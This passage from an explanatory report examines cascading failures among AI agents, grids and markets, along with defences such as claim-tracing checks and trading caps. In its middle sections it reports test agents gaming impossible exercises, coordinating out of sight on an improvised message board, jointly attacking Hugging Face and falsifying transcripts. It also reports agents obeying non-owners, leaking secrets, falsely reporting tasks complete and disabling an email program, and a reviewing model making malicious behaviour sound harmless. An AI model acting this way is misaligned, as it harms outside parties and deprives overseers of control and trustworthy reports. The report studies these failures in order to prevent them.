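Part of an agent's view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the company that provides its model, and part is specific to the client. Kohli based the providers' shares on worldwide chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. Combined with another study's estimate of how much models overlap, these shares give an average correlation of about 0.49 between two agents' views. *N* agents with an average correlation of ρ are as diverse as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number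 that approaches 1/ρ as *N* grows. A million agents would therefore have views as diverse as those of about two independent investors. Even with a great many providers of equal size, the equivalent number of independent investors would be only 3.5.

In the simulation, such uniformity did not cause market-wide selling. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones left the largest falls practically unchanged. An agent that prefers one share buys it and sells another, so agents with similar views crowd into the same shares without lowering the market as a whole.

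Market-wide selling came mainly from the risk checks. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a loss of 15%. Many agents therefore sell at once in a turbulent market, however they rate individual shares. When agents managed 5% of the market, their trades lowered the market by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with agents managing 10%, the market fell a further 8.6 percentage points. In the replay of the slower 2008 decline, the final low was slightly less deep because the agents had sold early and bought back before the market reached it.

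Selling by some agents can trigger selling by others because it makes prices more volatile, but this feedback was weak. The estimated propagation rate reached only 0.06, even in a harsher version with risk checks on every agent and agents managing up to 20% of the market. Most of the synchronised selling was therefore a common-cause response to turbulence the agents had not created.

Kohli also gave some agents a false, pessimistic view for five days:

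| Agents with the false view | Largest fall it caused |
|---|---|
| One provider with 10% of agents | 0.19% |
| One provider with 40% of agents | 0.67% |
| One provider with 80% of agents | 1.05% |
| All agents | 1.22% |

The finding that similar views are harmless to the market as a whole is limited by this test to views about which shares to prefer. If a widely used model began producing pessimistic assessments of shares in general, its agents would sell together without any risk check.

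The main result also depends on how many agents have risk checks, a number Kohli assumed without measurements of real agents. The simulated agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, and the model has no traders who buy when the agents sell. Nobody yet has data on real agents trading at this scale.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity exercises. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

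The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received an exercise that was impossible to solve as instructed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible in this way. Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to learn how the test was scored.

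The record contains clear signs that the attack spread between agents. On the morning of 11 July, one agent made a first breach, and another repeated it and posted the result on the board. The share of the board's agents involved in the attack then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. Agents also gave one another work. In a random sample of 30, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. METR concludes that the agents together reached several milestones they could not have reached alone.

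But many of the agents also behaved alike before they had any contact with each other. About 95% of those in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had started a different one five hours earlier. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently.

The strongest evidence of a shared disposition comes from OpenAI's first attempt to fix the problem. On 6 July it replaced the internal service agents had used to communicate, which erased their messages. New tests began on 7 July, and less than a day later a new set of agents was exchanging messages. These agents had probably acquired the tendency in training. OpenAI says that a message board had already emerged while it was training new research models in May and June, and that a fraction of its training and test samples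 deliberately let agents delegate work to one another. According to CyberScoop's article *OpenAI*, the company's report describes the incident as a failure of alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions) as much as of security.

Agents kept creating message boards independently, so the board was largely a product of their shared disposition. The attack depended much more on spread between agents. Without the posted result, some might have found their own way in, but hundreds would have been very unlikely to do so on the same day.

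### What data would separate spread from disposition

METR had transcripts from agents that had used the board, 1,074 of them running on the research model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, about 29% of the Sol agents joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the others. Agents with access to the same messages would then have responded differently depending on their model. This comparison is rough because the percentages come from rounded totals and the two groups may have been active at different times.

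A better comparison would include agents that never found the board. The transcripts selected for the investigation include no such group, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If agents running the same model on equally impossible exercises had left Hugging Face alone when they had no board, the channel would have been decisive. Researchers could also rerun the exercises with and without a channel, using both models. METR could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

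Finding out where the disposition came from would require access to the training process, which was outside the investigation's scope. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and suggests removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

The investigation also depended on one of the two models involved in the attack. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to review them. They found that its reviews often reflected the viewpoint of the agent under review and could make malicious behaviour sound harmless. They checked samples by hand but expect that some errors remain.

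### Six agents in a live test

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed a much smaller group of six agents. They gave the agents email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual computers, and connected them to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

The eleven main case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information or reported a task as complete when it was not. One agent disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In some cases, unsafe practices passed from one agent to another. Other attempts failed, including one in which an agent refused to help with email spoofing.

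These observations show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and one example is enough to show a weakness. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the functions that would have let them continue on their own. The study therefore offers little evidence about cascades that run without human involvement.

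The study also cannot separate the effect of a shared channel from that of a shared model, because all four agents on one Discord server ran on Kimi K2.5 and both agents on the other ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira and colleagues warn that as contact between agents becomes common, it could lead to wider coordination failures, but a laboratory study of six agents could not test that forecast.

### Five outages in five days

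In November 2026, a series of unrelated failures in the United States looked like a cascade. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) lists a failure of Microsoft's email service on 12 November, a nationwide halt to flights by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a reported outage at the payroll software company Workday on 13 November, and failures at United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. That day, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, relayed an unnamed technology expert's suggestion that AI programs that write and repair their own code might be overwhelming older systems.

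Mullin offered no technical evidence, and the organisations' own explanations give other causes. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a contractor's router installation had overloaded an FAA communications system, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). Microsoft said that its outage had nothing to do with AI agents, as International Business Times UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reports. At JPMorgan Chase, the cause appears to have been a software fault. Mullin himself relayed the assessment of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that the incidents were "individually unrelated", which is inconsistent with AI having caused them all.

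The FAA outage looks like a cascade inside one network. The system received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, similar to the flood of retries that a failing computer service can receive. The trouble reached 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for traffic between airports. Outlook India reported that investigators did not yet know why the installation had triggered the problem. Many causes therefore remain possible, but the lack of an explanation is not evidence for any of them, and nobody has identified a path from the FAA's network to a bank's software.

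Anyone who suspects that several failures are linked should first find out how many failures are normal. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Rob Karas of CISA said his team had compared that week's outages with the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit". This comparison covers the number of outages, not their size. Clusters also occur by chance more often than people might expect. If independent outages large enough for national news occurred once a week on average, five or more would fall in the same week about once in five years. After the first two or three, reporters may also cover outages that they would normally ignore.

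### Whether AI is heading for normal accidents

In *Viewpoint*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. They argue that AI systems are already highly complex and becoming more so, and that they will also become tightly coupled as algorithms increasingly interact directly. They conclude that a normal accident will eventually occur.

The Hugging Face incident supports the part about complexity. Agents that were meant to be isolated all relied on one internal service, which became an unplanned channel between them. Perrow's checklist includes common connections of this kind. Information was also indirect, since METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified small parts as a test. The end of the attack is partly unexplained too. Investigators do not know why many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same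 moment early on 12 July.

The case for tight coupling is weaker. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, led OpenAI's staff to a message board, but they decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI could pause its tests without harm, and paused several in early July, so the process was loosely coupled. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. If so, the incident came from a large, avoidable mistake and was not a system accident in Perrow's sense.

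Still, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours, while the outside investigators needed six days and about $400,000 of AI processing to reconstruct it. Operators who wait for a full explanation before stopping such a system will therefore act too late.

Kohli's simulation tests the effect of coupling alone. It compares the AI agents, which check risks every day and trade at once, with a traditional automated adviser that uses the same views but reviews each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' worst market falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the adviser's. Removing slack did harm, as Perrow would expect, but how often an agent trades is a design choice. This supports Leveson and colleagues' objection that coupling belongs to a particular design and not to a whole technology.

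The claim that an accident is only a matter of time also needs an estimate of how likely one is each year. An accident becomes more likely than not after about 69 years if the annual probability is 1%, but after just over three years if it is 20%. Bianchi and colleagues base their conclusion on the structure of AI systems, which isn't enough to distinguish between these cases.

Perrow's theory may understate the danger in one respect. It deals mainly with small failures that happen to coincide, but a shared model can make many parts fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 agents fails on 0.2% of days. If the failures are independent, about two agents fail on a typical day, and the others can often take over their work. If every failure comes from the shared model, no agent fails on 499 days out of 500, and on the remaining day all 1,000 fail, along with any backup that runs on the same model.

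## Choosing measures that stop a cascade

A measure that stops one kind of cascade may do nothing against another. Cutting demand could have averted the wider blackout in North America in 2003, but it could not stop the rise in voltage in Spain in 2025. The choice of measure therefore depends on what a failed part passes on to the rest of the network.

### Against shifting load

Spare capacity makes cascades smaller and, as Witthaut and Timme found, more local, but it is expensive, and growing demand can use it up.

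After a failure, operators can still cut demand, though this causes a small deliberate blackout. They can also split a grid into islands so that overloads cannot cross from one to another. An island stays powered only if its own generation can match its demand. Italy managed this after separating from its neighbours in 1993, but not in 2003. Planners should therefore decide in advance where to split the grid, so that supply and demand roughly balance on each side.

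Motter, in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (2004), proposed switching off nodes that carry little load. In his model every node exchanges traffic with every other, so a node at the edge adds load to the centre but relays almost nothing. In the ring of five stations, for example, the failure of station 5 overloads stations 2 and 3 if the tolerance is 50%. If an operator switches off station 4 before stations 2 and 3 fail, station 2 relays only between 1 and 3, which is its normal load, and three stations stay connected.

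Motter tested this on scale-free networks of 5,000 nodes by removing the five nodes with the highest load. At a tolerance of 50%, the cascade left about 6% of the network connected. When he also switched off the most effective number of low-load nodes, about 60% stayed connected. Removing the links whose load had risen the most kept about six times as much of the network connected as doing nothing.

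He calls the defence costless because it needs no new equipment, but in a power grid the nodes he switches off would be customers. Switching off a share *f* of the nodes leaves at most 1 − *f*, so the 60% result may have meant switching off up to 40%. The operator also has to act after the first failure and before the overloaded nodes fail. That might have been possible in Ohio in 2003, but protection relays can act within a second, so the operator would need to list the nodes to switch off in advance.

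Switching off a single link is sometimes enough to limit a cascade. Witthaut and Timme simulated every possible first link failure in a 500-node network and looked for the best second link to remove. At intermediate tolerances, removing that link reduced the number of disconnected nodes by more than half. At low tolerances, for over 90% of first failures, the best removal helped without itself disconnecting any nodes, because it moved traffic onto better routes. But at these tolerances the best link was usually far from the first failure, so finding it requires information about the whole network. These results are an upper limit on the benefit, since the researchers could try every link before choosing. In both studies traffic follows shortest paths, so a grid operator would have to repeat the search with real power flows.

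### Backup supply against lost support

When two networks depend on each other, backup supplies at some nodes can prevent a sudden collapse. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, modelled "reinforced" nodes, which keep themselves and every node still connected to them working after they lose contact with the giant component. For two fully interdependent random networks, the collapse stops being sudden once 17.56% of the nodes in each network are reinforced, whatever the average degree.

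In the example pair of networks with 1,000 nodes each, that means about 176 backups per network. The equations of Yuan and colleagues, applied to failures that start in one network, give these results:

| Nodes removed at random | Pairs still working without backups | Pairs still working with backups |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | about 635 | about 665 |
| 390 | none | about 460 |
| 490 | none | about 230 |
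| 510 | none | about 65 |

The backups make a large difference at 390 failures, but the pair of networks still loses more than two thirds of its working nodes between 490 and 510 failures. An operator who has removed the sudden collapse should therefore check how many nodes would keep working at realistic levels of damage.

The share of nodes that need a backup falls quickly if some nodes can do without the other network. If only 80% of the nodes in each network depend on the other, about 7% need a backup. The share rises with the number of networks, to about 35% for three that fully depend on one another. Yuan and colleagues also coupled a map of a US power grid to an artificial scale-free network, with 65% of the nodes dependent on the other network. Backups for about 2% of nodes were enough in that test, which left out overloads.

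The model assumes that one backup can keep a whole cut-off neighbourhood running. A generator that supplies only its own substation would achieve much less. The backup also has to last as long as the other network takes to restart fully.

Operators can also repair connections during the cascade. La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein (2018), in *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks*, propose reconnecting isolated groups of nodes to the giant component. Valdez and colleagues point out that a small effort could stop a cascade during the slow stage near the threshold. Operators can use this stage only if they have spare connections ready.

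### Limits on retries and automatic trading

In the earlier example, retries kept a service with a capacity of 100 requests a second overloaded after a five-second fault. If callers limit retries to 10% of the normal 80 new requests a second, the load after the fault is at most 88 a second, so the queue shrinks and answers are on time again after about 19 seconds. But some requests that would have succeeded on a second attempt are not retried. Where several services call one another, allowing retries in only one layer also helps. With three layers and three attempts each, this reduces the calls per click from 27 to 3.

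Longer delays between retries give the service time to recover, but they only postpone the extra load. If every caller waits exactly one minute, about 1,200 retries arrive within 15 seconds and overload the service again. If each caller instead waits a random time of up to two minutes, the retries add only 10 to 15 requests a second, which the service can handle.

The service can also refuse any request it could not answer within two seconds. It then spends its full capacity on useful answers and recovers without any change to the programs that call it. This works only if refusing takes much less work than answering, and it means some customers get an immediate refusal. It is a safer choice when the service's owner does not control the calling programs.

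A trading halt is the market equivalent of refusing requests. The five-second pause in 2010 coincided with the end of the fall in E-mini prices. But traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, so a halt can also bring selling forward, which economists call the magnet effect. An exchange can look for this effect by comparing trading just before prices reach the limit with trading after similar falls where no limit was near.

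Kohli tested several restraints on the AI agents in his simulated market. He measured how far the agents' own trades lowered the market in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Restraint | Change in the fall caused by agents | Days on which the cap applied |
|---|---|---|
| Spread each sale over five days | −24% | |
| Give agents different risk thresholds | −52% | |
| Cap agents' trading at 10% of normal volume once it passes 20% | −35% | 14.6% |
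| Cap it at 5% once it passes 10% | −59% | 54.4% |
| First three together | −63% | 0.7% |

The strictest cap worked almost as well as the combination, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days, while the combination had no measurable cost for clients. Different thresholds worked best when agents sold in response to volatility, and slower selling worked best when they sold in response to losses. Kohli's agents never anticipate the cap, so his results cannot show whether it would produce a magnet effect.

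### Checks on what AI agents tell one another

A check at each handoff lowers the chance that an error passes from one agent to the next. In the earlier one-way chain of five agents, 72% of errors reach the end. If each of the four handoffs has a check that independently catches half of the errors, about 4% get through. If all four checks miss the same errors, 36% get through. Whether the checks differ from one another therefore matters more than how many there are.

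Xie and colleagues built a check that traces where each claim came from. It intercepts every message between agents, splits it into single claims and compares each with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that agree with the record pass, but if any claim contradicts it, the check returns the whole message to its sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. The check has three modes, which differ in how they handle claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

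Xie and colleagues tested the modes on three frameworks, using false claims stated plainly, presented as company policy or presented as an urgent security fix. These are the averages:

| Protection | Error kept out of the final result | Usable result without the error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
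| Tracing; new claims pass with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Tracing; new claims checked if they come from a central agent | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Tracing; all new claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail, a filter that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. In a separate test, an unprotected run used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds, so tracing uses roughly three to eight times as many tokens. The result for AGrail shows that an assessor has to count usable results, because a filter can keep an error out of the final report by preventing the team from finishing any report.

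The often-quoted figure of "at least 89%" is an average for the least strict mode. In LangGraph, a framework with a central agent, that mode kept out only 58% of the false claims presented as company policy. None of the three modes kept out more than 77% of the false security fixes in the same framework. The researchers built the reference collection used to check new claims. A team without a reliable record of its private facts will do worse against errors about them. The attackers in the test did not adapt to the defence.

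A warning that the next agent can ignore is a poor substitute for a check that can stop a message. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but stopped blocking the claims it flagged, the error stayed out of only 3% of final results, compared with 2% without any protection. Each run still used about 35,000 tokens.

### Keeping useful links while reducing spread

Removing links between agents also reduces spread, but it makes a majority vote less accurate. The table below shows the spread that Niu and colleagues measured in a team of six and the vote accuracy their formula gives if each agent alone is right 65% of the time and errors are independent.

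| Links per agent | Calculated accuracy of the vote | Agents that adopted a false answer at once (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 76% | 1.67 |

Going from two links to four adds about 5 percentage points of accuracy and doubles the immediate spread. A fifth link exposes one more agent to the error but adds no accuracy, because it makes the number of votes even and so allows ties. The table combines calculated accuracy figures with results from an experiment that did not measure the accuracy of a vote.

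Better checking can preserve more of a network's benefit than removing links. In a simulated network of 32 agents with 16 links each, large outbreaks occurred in 26.6% of runs when two in three exposures led to adoption, and in 4.6% when only one in three did. Halving the links to 8 per agent would lower the propagation rate by the same amount, but would also reduce the vote's accuracy from 90% to 83%.

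If links must be removed, the first candidates are those that give one agent many more connections than the rest. Niu and colleagues prove that, when every agent needs at least a given number of two-way links, the propagation rate is lowest if each agent has exactly that number. The proof assumes that all agents are equally easy to convince.

### How much independence different models buy

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends countering a cause of failure that all agents share, such as a poisoned data feed, by using different models, separating groups of agents, or blocking the harmful action itself. Blocking is the most dependable option when the danger is one irreversible action, such as a very large sale, because it works whatever misled the agents.

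The evidence on using different models is mixed. Adding providers barely changed the worst falls in Kohli's market, but *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a much larger benefit in another simulation. When the correlation between models fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the factor by which AI multiplied risk fell from 1.52 to 1.08. That simulation also adjusted how widely firms used AI, so the lower correlation may not explain the whole improvement.

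A very large group of agents is equivalent to about 1.4 independent decision-makers when the correlation between agents is 0.7, and to about 3.3 when it is 0.3. Even this large reduction in correlation adds the equivalent of only about two independent decision-makers. Buying models from different companies may not achieve that reduction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two less capable models from the same company.

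Using different models also does not help if they all read the same false document. A separate source may protect a team even without a second model. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, it protected the agents whose own source had a better stated rating than the false report.

### A worked choice for six agents

Suppose a coordinator and five workers prepare reports that compare suppliers. The coordinator assigns the questions and writes the final text. The workers search a shared document store and report only to the coordinator. All six run on the same model.

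In this system, a failed agent mainly passes on wrong information. A cascade is most likely to start with the coordinator, because in tests a central agent's errors spread much further than a worker's. A common-cause failure is also possible, because the agents share a model and a document store. To distinguish a common-cause failure from a cascade, the owner can give all six agents the same questions without letting them communicate.

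Suppose that 12% of reports contain a serious false statement. In 8% of reports, one agent introduced the statement and the others relied on it. In the other 4%, all six agents make the same mistake when asked separately.

The first measure is a check that can block the coordinator's messages and the final report. In LangGraph, checking only the central agent's new claims kept the error out of 77% to 96% of results, about as many as checking every agent's. If the check stops 80% of the errors that spread, 1.6% of reports still contain one. But a check that uses the same model and documents will probably miss the shared mistakes, which leaves 5.6% of reports with a serious error.

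The second measure is therefore to give the check its own source, such as the suppliers' original contracts. If this catches half of the shared mistakes, the total falls to 3.6%. Removing links would help little here because each worker is connected only to the coordinator.

Afterwards, the owner should insert harmless false statements at each of the six agents, in both plain and persuasive wording, and compare the results with those from the same test before the change. The main figure is the share of reports that are both usable and free of the inserted error. The owner should also record how many correct claims the check blocks, how many tokens it uses, and how often it approves a mistake that all six agents share.

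Ordinary reports would take too long to show the benefit of the second measure, because telling an error rate of 5.6% from one of 3.6% would take roughly 1,700 reports under each arrangement. Test questions known to mislead the model need far fewer runs, because a shared mistake is likely in each one. Even so, 100 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The owner should repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions or the document store.
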